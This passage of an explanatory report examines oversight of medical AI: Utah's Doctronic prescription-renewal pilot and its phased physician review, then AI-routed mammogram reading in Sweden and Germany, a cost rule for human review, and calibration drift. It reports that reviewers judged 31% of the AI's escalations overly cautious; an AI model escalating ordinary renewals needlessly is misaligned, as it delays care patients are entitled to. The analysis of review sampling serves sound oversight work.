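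The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that painkillers are excluded, but this can only mean addictive ones, since ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib are on the list of drugs the AI may renew. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. The contract leaves that number to "the accepted standard of care" for each drug.

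### From the request to the pharmacy

Suppose a patient has run out of refills for a blood-pressure tablet she has taken for years. She opens a free account, proves her identity through an outside company, and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers. If it cannot read the label, it notifies her and gives her an email address for technical support. Otherwise it looks her up in Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescription records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.

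The chatbot then asks about eight subjects:

- the exact drug, dose, frequency and way of taking it
- the condition it treats
- how well it is working
- side effects
- other medicines and supplements that might interact with it
- recent illnesses, changes in chronic conditions and any blood tests the drug requires
- allergies
- symptoms related to the drug or the condition

If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

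A case can reach a physician in three ways. The software escalates it if the answers conflict, the case is too complex or something suggests a complication. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that an AI issued the prescription, can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The AI gets nearly all its information about the patient's health from the patient. The label and the Surescripts record can confirm the prescription, but not whether her kidneys still work well enough for her to take the drug. The automatic rules can respond only to problems she mentions. A pharmacist who has filled her other prescriptions may notice an interaction she forgot to report, so the pharmacist's route can catch problems that the automatic rules miss.

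Doctronic's AI approves a renewal request or passes it on, like software under the new insurance rules. It may also deny some requests, since the contract calls for a count of denials. Having software only approve requests or pass them on protects insurance patients from wrongful denials, but Doctronic's AI will approve renewals alone, and a wrongly renewed prescription can injure someone.

### The three phases

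| Phase | Patients | What physicians check | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy gets the prescription | Staging |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward | Delegated routing, with full retrospective review |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Delegated routing, with sampled retrospective review |

The AI gains authority only at the start of Phase 2, when its approvals begin to take effect without a physician's sign-off. Its authority doesn't change when Phase 3 starts, but physicians stop reviewing 90% or more of its work.

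Accounts conflict on how many renewals physicians would review first. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that they would review the first 250 in each class of drugs, and Nonalgorithmic gave a similar description in November. The contract specifies the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and does not divide them by drug. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, reads it the same way in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

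The contract as signed requires reviews for 250 patients in total before issue, and then for 1,000 afterward. If those numbers applied to each of the nine drug classes on the list, the contract would require 2,250 reviews before issue and another 9,000 afterward. Doctronic may review more than it has to, and the director of the state's AI office can change the protocol in writing.

### A gate that opens by counting

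The contract does not name anyone who must approve the move from one phase to the next, and it sets no minimum results for advancing. In Phase 1, Doctronic reports how often the AI approves a request, how often the physicians agree with the AI and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault. Phase 2 adds the rates at which patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and Phase 3 adds patient satisfaction and speed. As written, the contract would let the AI enter Phase 2 with patient 251 even if physicians had rejected four in ten of its renewals.

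The state's AI office receives monthly reports, may impose further safeguards and may end the contract at any time for any reason. Those powers are broad enough for the office to keep Doctronic in Phase 1 or send it back there. But a promotion goes ahead unless officials act to prevent it, as with the refund shop's 24-hour timer.

Officials seem to be paying attention. Three months after the launch, they wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot's progress, that they needed more time before drawing firm conclusions. However, Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the five people overseeing the program are all AI specialists and none is a doctor.

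The evidence Doctronic offered before the pilot concerned a different task. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits that was co-written by its chief executive, Matt Pavelle. The AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study has little bearing on whether the AI can tell when a patient should stop taking a drug she has used for years.

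### What 250 cases can show

If physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found no serious errors, the state could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below about 1.2%. The calculation is the same as for the refund shop's 300 rechecks, and 1.2% is roughly the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ falls to 5%. Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives approximately the same limit. If reviewers found no serious errors among all 1,250 patients in Phases 1 and 2, the limit would fall to 0.24%.

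Whether these limits are low enough depends on how many people use the service. At 100,000 renewals a year, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors, and 0.24% would mean 240. If the state decided it could accept one serious error in 200 renewals, it would need about 600 clean cases, more than twice the 250 that Phase 1 requires. The contract includes no reason for that number.

One serious error would raise the limit after 250 cases from 1.2% to about 1.9%. Without a pass mark set in advance, someone would then have to decide whether to continue after already seeing the result.

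The drugs also differ greatly. If the first 250 patients each renewed one drug, each drug on the list would average 1.3 patients. After 1,250 patients the average would be about 6.5, but many drugs would have had fewer reviews or none, since most people take a few common ones. Six clean renewals of flecainide would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 39% for that drug. This is a good argument for the rule that Medical Economics described, because 250 reviews in each class would give blood thinners their own upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate, however many people renewed allergy tablets.

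All these limits hold only if the physicians recognize every serious error they see. If they caught only 44%, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, 250 reviews without a detected error would rule out only error rates above about 2.7%.

Another assumption is that the software stays the same. Doctronic plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and to update its guidelines and safety settings regularly. These changes are sensible, but the version that reaches Phase 3 may differ from the one physicians reviewed in Phase 1. The contract does not restart the count after an update.

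### What a monthly sample can find

In Phase 3, physicians review 5–10% of renewals. Suppose the AI renews 300 prescriptions in a month and gets 1% of them wrong. A 10% sample contains 30 cases, and the chance that at least one of them is an error is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. With a 5% sample the chance is 14%, so at either rate the physicians would find no errors in most months.

| Cases reviewed | Chance of including any error, if 5% are wrong | If 1% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong |
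|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 250 | Over 99% | 92% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 63% |

A small sample is enough to reveal that the AI has started making mistakes in one case out of twenty. Reliably detecting errors in one case out of a hundred would take about 300 reviews, or ten months at 30 reviews a month.

The figures in the table depend on the number of cases reviewed, so the percentage alone is not very informative. If Doctronic renewed 30,000 prescriptions a month, even a 5% sample would contain 1,500 cases, and the physicians would almost certainly see examples of an error that occurred in 1% of cases. A percentage therefore gives the weakest check when the service is small, which is when people know least about it. The state could fix this by requiring review of 5–10% of cases or 300 cases a month, whichever was greater, and of all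 cases if there were fewer than 300.

It could also help physicians choose which renewals to review. The contract calls for "structured" sampling but doesn't explain how to select the cases. Reviewing every blood-thinner renewal and very few for allergy tablets would probably prevent more harm than a random sample of the same size, though the state would still need some random cases to estimate the overall error rate. Doctronic will also analyze escalated cases every quarter, but a physician has already handled those, and the errors that matter most are in approvals that nobody reviewed.

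The company uses a second language model to review every conversation for safety problems, but neither model can detect a missing blood test.

Finding an error in a sample helps the state judge the AI, but it helps only the patients whose cases are in the sample. A 10% sample leaves nine in ten errors uncorrected. Even when a case is sampled, the physician might not review it until a month later, after the patient has finished a 30-day supply. A 90-day supply leaves more time to call the patient.

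### The first results

Results from the first five months came out in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that the AI escalated the other 28%. Reviewers judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

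For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing 720, and the first reviewer disagreed with about 65 of these. The AI escalated the other 280, of which about 87 did not need a physician. The unnecessary escalations wasted time and the disputed renewals might have caused harm, so a single accuracy figure combining them would be hard to interpret.

The AI clearly did some useful sorting. If "overly cautious" means that the reviewer would have renewed the prescription, a program that approved everything would have matched the reviewers in about 74% of cases. The AI matched them in 91% of the cases it approved.

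The company prefers a higher figure, 97%, obtained by counting a recommendation as correct if *either* of two reviewing physicians agreed with it. Out of 100 recommendations, the first physician agrees with 91 and rejects nine. A second physician reviews those nine and agrees with the AI on six, which raises the agreement rate to 97% although the AI's recommendations haven't changed. A third reviewer might raise it to 98%, and under this rule no additional reviewer can lower it.

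The opposite rule would count a recommendation as correct only if both physicians agreed with it. Suppose the second physician had reviewed all 100 cases and also rejected nine, including three that the first had rejected. Then 15 recommendations would have at least one objection, and the agreement rate would be 85%. So the same AI could score 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on how evaluators treated split decisions.

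Asking a second physician is reasonable because doctors differ, and an objection that a colleague does not share may be a matter of taste. The 3% of recommendations that both physicians rejected are probably a better estimate of clear mistakes than the 9% that one rejected. But the 97% figure should appear next to the 91%, with a description of how the second physicians chose their cases. If they reviewed only the first physician's objections, they could not have caught errors that the first physician had approved.

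The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and knowing the AI's decision may have swayed them. A blind recheck like the refund shop's, but done by outside physicians, would avoid both problems.

### Thirteen renewals that both reviewers rejected

In October 2026 the Salt Lake City public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on thirteen renewals that raised safety concerns.

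Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is less than 26%, far below the 72% in the earlier results. The two figures probably have different denominators. Many people may have dropped out before the AI made any recommendation, for example because their drug was not on the list or the software could not match the label.

If the 13 renewals were among those fewer than 600, they made up more than 2% of the total, close to the 3% that both physicians rejected in the earlier data. A safety concern does not mean that a patient was injured, and in Phase 1 a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The state had also reported earlier that none of the disagreements posed more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". But at the same rate, about 20 renewals that two physicians would consider unsafe would go to pharmacies among the first 1,000 patients of Phase 2, and a physician would review them only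 afterward.

That is some evidence for keeping the AI in Phase 1, but how strong is unclear because nobody has reported an equivalent figure for human prescribers. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If two physicians reviewed 600 of those renewals as closely, they might object to 13 or more.

### Agreement and patients' health

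An agreement rate does not measure what happened to the patient. A patient who forgets to mention a new kidney problem can mislead both the AI and the reviewer, and the record will show that they agreed.

The state also planned to track whether patients kept taking their medicine, along with safety, access and cost, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Three months in, the state's AI office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of the outcome measures for the later phases. It had heard anecdotally that people liked being able to use the service at night and in other languages.

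Measuring safety first makes sense, but it leaves the state with little data beyond agreement rates at the end of Phase 1, when the state decides whether to let the AI act alone.

Doctronic also claims that there have been no adverse events. The contract requires it to report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a company that renews prescriptions over the internet may not learn of many bad outcomes. If a patient faints two weeks after a renewal because her dose is now too high, she will probably go to a hospital, which may have no reason to contact Doctronic.

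A proper comparison would use insurance or hospital records to follow Doctronic's patients and similar patients who renewed in the usual way. Suppose one ordinary renewal in 1,000 leads to a hospital visit and the AI doubles that rate. Researchers would then need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The pilot is far too small for that, but it could show whether patients miss fewer doses, because gaps in treatment are much more common than hospital visits.

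The potential benefit deserves as much attention as the risk. Someone who cannot get an appointment may stop taking their blood-pressure tablets, and a physician who compares the AI's renewal with an ideal one will not record that harm. An AI that makes slightly more mistakes than a doctor could still improve health overall if it reaches enough people who would otherwise go without their medication, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

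### What the AI cannot see

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi criticized the pilot in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found nothing in the public documents to show that the AI has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They write that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have. This matters for drugs that are safe only with regular blood tests, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure.

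The chatbot asks whether the patient has had the tests she needs, but she may remember having blood taken in the spring without knowing that the result was abnormal.

In May, state officials had considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), they acknowledged the advantages but argued that requiring access would exceed the standard in comparable settings, where clinicians often renew prescriptions without the full record.

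How convincing this is depends on whom the AI replaces. A patient with no regular doctor loses little by using it, because she might otherwise go to an urgent-care clinic, where the clinician also relies on what she says. But a patient who switches from her own clinic because the AI is faster loses a check, since the clinic would have had her latest blood tests on the screen when it renewed the drug. The state could omit the requirement for most drugs and still demand a recent test result for the few that need one. A photograph of the result might be enough, since Doctronic already accepts a photograph of the label.

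Jaiswal and colleagues also ask who answers for a mistake. A doctor who renews the wrong drug risks losing their license. With Doctronic, responsibility is spread among the company, its physicians, the state, the pharmacy and the patient, who accepted terms of service that limit damages and require arbitration. The contract preserves patients' legal remedies and the company carries malpractice insurance, but the state has agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI issued. From Phase 2 onward, a pharmacy can fill a prescription before the named physician has seen the case.

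### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, wrote to the AI office on April 20 to call for the pilot's suspension. Its members worried about automatically renewing drugs with side effects and interactions, and objected that they had heard of the agreement only after the state made it. The board's chair told Perrone that he and his colleagues had learned of the program from the news. The contract, signed three months before the launch, provides for sharing the pilot's benchmark results with the state medical board.

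The state answered the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed. Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it included many of their suggestions, according to KPCW's *Medical licensing board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (2026). They promised to work with the board on later steps but did not suspend the pilot. They also stressed that a physician reviews every recommendation during Phase 1, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

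That last point is a fair answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since a physician still has to approve each renewal, but it doesn't answer an objection to Phase 2, when that approval is no longer required. Working with the board is also a weaker commitment than letting it decide. The state could have given the board, or a few physicians it trusted, the power to approve the move to Phase 2 against a published pass mark. The pilot could then have continued with a real promotion gate between its phases.

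In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal-medicine doctors, took a milder position, urging the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Physicians have a professional interest in who may prescribe, and Doctronic has a commercial one, so an independent check of the data would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

Utah has started a review in which ten volunteer clinicians are checking Doctronic's results, according to Nonalgorithmic. They may adopt the opinions of Doctronic's physicians unless they decide some cases without seeing those opinions, including renewals to which nobody objected.

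### Where the pilots stand

The most recent public descriptions, from the summer of 2026, put Doctronic in Phase 1, and by early December there was no public sign that it had moved on. Perrone reported in July that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. Pavelle described the arrangement to Fierce Healthcare as "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work". If that is accurate, the physicians are doing the kind of approval work that reviewers in the experiments often did badly, though the 13 rejected renewals are a reassuring sign that they are reading at least some of the cases.

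It is unclear why Phase 1 has lasted so long. Doctronic may have had fewer than 250 patients complete the process, it may be counting by drug class after all, or officials may be holding it back. The last explanation would be the most encouraging, but the state has not published the count or a decision to wait. The contract's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and it allows one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still running in November.

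Utah has also approved a 12-month pilot by Legion Health, though the Utah Department of Commerce says the pilot is not an endorsement of the product. On October 5, 2026, the state announced three more pilots, for first prescriptions of acne treatments, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It has also signed contracts with two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, as Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports.

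The acne pilot gives the AI a harder task without giving it more authority. Doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), as they did at the start of Doctronic's pilot. A first prescription requires a diagnosis and a choice of drug, whereas a renewal repeats a choice a clinician has already made, so even a perfect record with Doctronic's renewals would be weak evidence for letting an AI treat acne alone. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots have outside evaluators from the start. Doctronic's physicians had been grading their own company's AI for months before anyone else began to check.

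## Breast screening in Sweden and Germany: AI decides how many people read a scan

Utah's contract sets no pass mark for letting Doctronic's AI act alone, but Swedish researchers set one for AI in breast screening. They decided in advance how much worse the results with AI could be and still pass. They then randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without AI, and followed them for at least two years.

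European screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany the two work independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. Nearly all this effort goes into the scans of healthy women, since German screening finds cancer in about six women in 1,000. Double reading found only about 70% of cancers in the German program between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Many countries are short of radiologists, so they want to know which scans need a second reading.

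### The Swedish trial

The trial, called MASAI, enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The riskiest 1% had an extra flag, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

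Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were supposed to display only after finishing their own reading. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

This is a limited form of delegated routing. The AI alone decided which scans had fewer readers, but it did not decide the outcome of any case, because a radiologist read every scan and only people could recall a woman.

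| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44.2% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

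Removing a second reader cannot by itself find more cancers, so the increase probably came from the AI's scores and marks. The trial tested routing and advice together, so it cannot separate their effects. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score in advance so that they would look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms about low-risk ones. Other designers try to prevent this kind of influence.

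The radiologists still used their own judgment, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose scans carried the extra flag. Without that restraint, false alarms would have risen sharply. But 11 of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening scans a year, and less practiced readers might reject fewer of the AI's mistakes. The trial also used only one AI product and one make of X-ray machine.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

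Finding more cancers does not prove that a screening method is safe. Some breast cancers would never have harmed the woman, and finding them, known as overdiagnosis, exposes her to needless treatment. Screening could also find more cancers overall while a lone reader misses dangerous ones that a second reader would have caught. Such a miss comes to light only months later, perhaps when the woman feels a lump.

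An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. Interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. If dropping the second reader had caused dangerous cancers to be missed, the AI group should have had more interval cancers.

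In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases against 93. They had decided beforehand that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so they could rule out an increase above 18%, and AI-supported screening passed.

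The trial narrowly passed its own test. If the two groups had had identical rates, the interval would have reached about 1.34 and the trial would have failed. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, and the researchers, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), note that the trial was too small to show an improvement.

The 20% margin also allows a larger rise in avoidable misses than it suggests, because no reader could have caught most interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the screening scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31% of cases. If the same share applied in Sweden, readers could have caught about 29 of the comparison group's 93 interval cancers. A 20% increase in the total would add about 19 cases,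 raising the number of avoidable misses by almost two-thirds.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Overdiagnosis can inflate that figure, because finding a harmless cancer counts as a success. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have found in time, and some might never have caused trouble. Reassuringly, 53 of the extra 76 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into nearby tissue, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early growths than the group screened without AI. Results from the next screening round would help show how many of the extra findings mattered.

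### Germany's "normal" labels and warnings

In Germany, by contrast, two radiologists still read every scan in PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that labeled about 57% of scans "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and picked out the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of those suspicious scans normal, the software displayed a warning, showed the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider.

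With the warnings, the radiologist decides first and the AI checks the decision, which reverses the roles in staged autonomy. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They had good reason to take the warnings seriously, since about one in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, though the other radiologist may have flagged some of these scans anyway. Only follow-up can show how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct.

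After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same number of women either way. Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry here than in the Swedish trial, because early growths that had not become invasive accounted for more than half of the increase.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software. Some used it to get through the "normal" scans quickly, then switched back to their usual software for the harder ones. This left the comparison group with a disproportionate share of likely cancers. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for it by giving more weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, based on the radiologists involved and the AI's label. The result held in several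 checks, but weighting cannot correct for reasons that nobody recorded. MASAI's radiologists avoided the problem by rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read.

The "normal" label was officially only advice, but radiologists seem to have given scans with that label a lighter review. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labeled normal and 30 seconds on unlabeled ones. Some of that difference is sensible, since normal scans are easier to read. But radiologists found cancer in 1.3 of every 10,000 "normal" scans when at least one of the two readers used the AI software, and in 2.3 of every 10,000 when neither did. The lower rate with AI could mean that the label made readers less careful, but the rates rest on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists chose which scans to read with AI, so the gap may not be real.

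### When a person should look

Both studies depend on a judgment about which scans deserve a radiologist's time. A simple rule captures the trade-off. Let *p* be the chance of an error, *L* the loss if an error happens and *c* the cost of human review. The AI should settle a case alone when

*p*(AI) × *L* < *p*(human) × *L* + *c*

The left side is the expected loss if the AI decides alone. The right side is the expected loss after a person reviews the case, plus the cost of the review.

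Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed cancer counts as a loss of $100,000 and a reading costs $10.

| Scan | Cancers missed per 10,000, AI alone | Cancers missed per 10,000, radiologist | Expected cost, AI alone | Expected cost, radiologist | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2 | 1.5 | $20 | $15 + $10 = $25 | AI |
| Medium risk | 20 | 10 | $200 | $100 + $10 = $110 | Radiologist |

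Rearranging the rule shows that review is worthwhile when [*p*(AI) − *p*(human)] × *L* is more than *c*. The benefit of review depends on how many errors the reviewer would prevent, not on how many the AI makes. A radiologist adds nothing on a scan where nobody could see the cancer, however deadly it is. With these figures, a reading is worthwhile if it prevents more than one missed cancer in 10,000 scans. The same rule applies to Sweden's decision about whether to use a second radiologist, if *p*(AI) becomes the error rate of one radiologist with AI and *p*(human) that of two.

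The only error counted so far is a missed cancer, but a radiologist can also recall a healthy woman. Suppose each such false alarm counts as a loss of $500 in tests and anxiety, and radiologists recall 1% of the women with low-risk scans. The expected cost of having a radiologist read a low-risk scan then rises from $25 to $30. The AI's cost stays at $20 because it clears every low-risk scan and so raises no false alarms. This strengthens the case for letting the AI decide, but the radiologist would be the better choice if a missed cancer counted as more than $300,000, because radiologists miss slightly fewer cancers.

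Suppose a suspicious scan has a 2% chance of showing cancer. If the AI recalls every woman with such a scan, it misses no cancers but raises a false alarm 98% of the time, at an expected cost of $490. The expected cost is about $257, including the reading, if a radiologist decides and misses one in 20 of these cancers while recalling 30% of the healthy women, so the radiologist should decide. An organization might sensibly let the same AI clear low-risk scans alone but require a radiologist's approval for every recall.

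This differs from the rule for insurance claims, which lets software make the decision less likely to harm the patient. In screening, clearing a scan can do the worst harm, and the only argument for delegating that decision is that such harm is extremely rare among low-scoring scans.

### When the cutoff stops working

The rule requires probabilities, but a score from 1 to 10 provides only a ranking. An AI is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. For example, cancer should turn up in 2 of every 10,000 scans that it gives a risk of 2 in 10,000. An AI can rank scans well and still be badly calibrated. If the true miss rates for the low-risk scan were five times higher than in the example, for both the AI and the radiologist, the AI would cost $100 and the radiologist $90. The AI would keep clearing scans that a person should read, with no sign of the error on the screen.

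In both studies, the developers set the cutoffs so that a chosen share of scans would fall on each side, without weighing the harm of a missed cancer. Those shares shifted in use. Transpara was supposed to give about 10% of scans a score of 10, but only 7.2% received it, so about 1,500 scans went to one radiologist when the design implied two.

A change in the population can have the same effect. In PRAIM's comparison group, radiologists found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women at a first screening and 5.2 at later ones, so a cutoff based mostly on returning women could understate the risk when a program invites a new age group, as recent guidelines recommend. New X-ray machines can also shift the scores. Researchers ran Google's mammography AI in shadow mode, where it could not affect anyone's care, on 9,266 live cases at 12 British sites. The scans differed enough from the earlier data that the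 researchers had to reset the threshold (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*).

Software updates also change what a cutoff means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, compares two versions of one AI on the same program's scans. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers that scored 10 stayed at about 45%. The update was an improvement, but a clinic that kept 10 as its cutoff would have sent a different set of scans to two readers.

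A clinic can check within days whether the usual share of scans falls above the cutoff. This would reveal many faults in the scores, but the AI can pick the wrong scans without changing the share. Detecting that error from interval cancers takes years.

### A trial as a promotion gate

MASAI is the clearest example so far of evidence that could support a promotion gate. Random assignment made the comparison fair, the researchers set the pass mark before seeing the results, and a cancer registry helped identify the cancers.

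The evidence also came in stages, starting with a safety check in 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that cancer detection was 6.1 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, which suggested that detection had not fallen but did not prove that it had improved. Among the participating radiologists, only the principal investigator learned of this result before enrollment ended, so it could not make the others trust the AI more. Full detection figures followed in 2025 and interval cancer figures in 2026.

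After a trial, health authorities still have to decide whether to adopt the system, under what limits, and whether the evidence applies to the software they can buy. Almost five years passed between MASAI's first participant and its main result, and by then the developer had released newer versions of Transpara. Repeating the trial for every update would be impossible. A screening program could instead keep a fixed set of old scans, including some from women who later had interval cancers, and require each new version to do at least as well on them before use.

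### What health authorities have decided

Britain is running its own trial before changing its program. EDITH began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, has £10 million in funding and will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The National Health Service (NHS) will change how it reads scans only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice, according to a Chinese news agency report, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026).

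EDITH compares standard double reading with two alternatives, according to the trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025). In one, AI replaces the second reader. In the other, AI sends low-risk scans to one person and high-risk scans to two, much as in Sweden, and the highest-risk scans always go to further review. The researchers want to find at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, with no more than two extra recalls. They will also compare AI products and work out how to monitor them after a national rollout.

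The main analysis will come before the interval-cancer results, which need more than three years of follow-up. If the NHS decides on the main analysis alone, it will rely on detection, although Sweden's large rise in detection came with only a small and uncertain fall in interval cancers. British women also wait three years between screenings, compared with up to two in MASAI, so a missed cancer has longer to grow. The NHS could reduce the risk by adopting AI provisionally and committing to restore double reading if the interval-cancer results are bad.

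In Germany, the Federal Joint Committee decides what public health insurance covers. Its impartial members described adding AI to double reading as increasingly important, but this was a comment on a draft regulation, not an approval (G-BA (2025)). Ireland's health service was still "exploring" AI for breast screening in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

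### Reading with no radiologist

A person reads every scan in MASAI, PRAIM and EDITH, so none of them directly tests letting an AI clear a scan alone, as an AI already does for some skin cancer referrals in England. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans the AI labeled normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read, recalled 15% fewer women than in the comparison group, and still found 16.7% more cancers.

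Those figures make a good case for a trial, but not yet for adoption. The calculation counts a cancer as lost only if the radiologists had found it, so it leaves out any that both they and the AI missed. If the "normal" label made radiologists less careful, the calculation also understates how many cancers a careful reader would have found.

A proper test would randomly assign women with low-risk scans either to a radiologist or to no reader, then count interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening. If one in 1,000 of these women develops an interval cancer, the trial would need about 470,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase when there is really no difference. With 57% of scans labeled normal, that means screening about 1.7 million women. A national program could do this, since Britain screens 2.1 million women each year, but a single region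 could not.

Radiologists also act on symptoms that women report, which accounted for 169 of the 1,110 recalls in MASAI's AI group. An AI that analyzes only the X-ray would have cleared any of these women whose scans looked normal. A screening program with no radiologist would need another way to escalate such cases. It would also need a person to read scans that the software cannot score, which made up 0.7% of the AI group.

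## Skin cancer referrals in England: AI discharges some patients alone

In the breast-screening studies, a radiologist read every scan. Some English hospitals give AI more autonomy in cases of suspected skin cancer. DERM, an AI from the London company Skin Analytics, examines a close-up photograph of the patient's mole or sore. If DERM labels it harmless, the hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist seeing the photograph.

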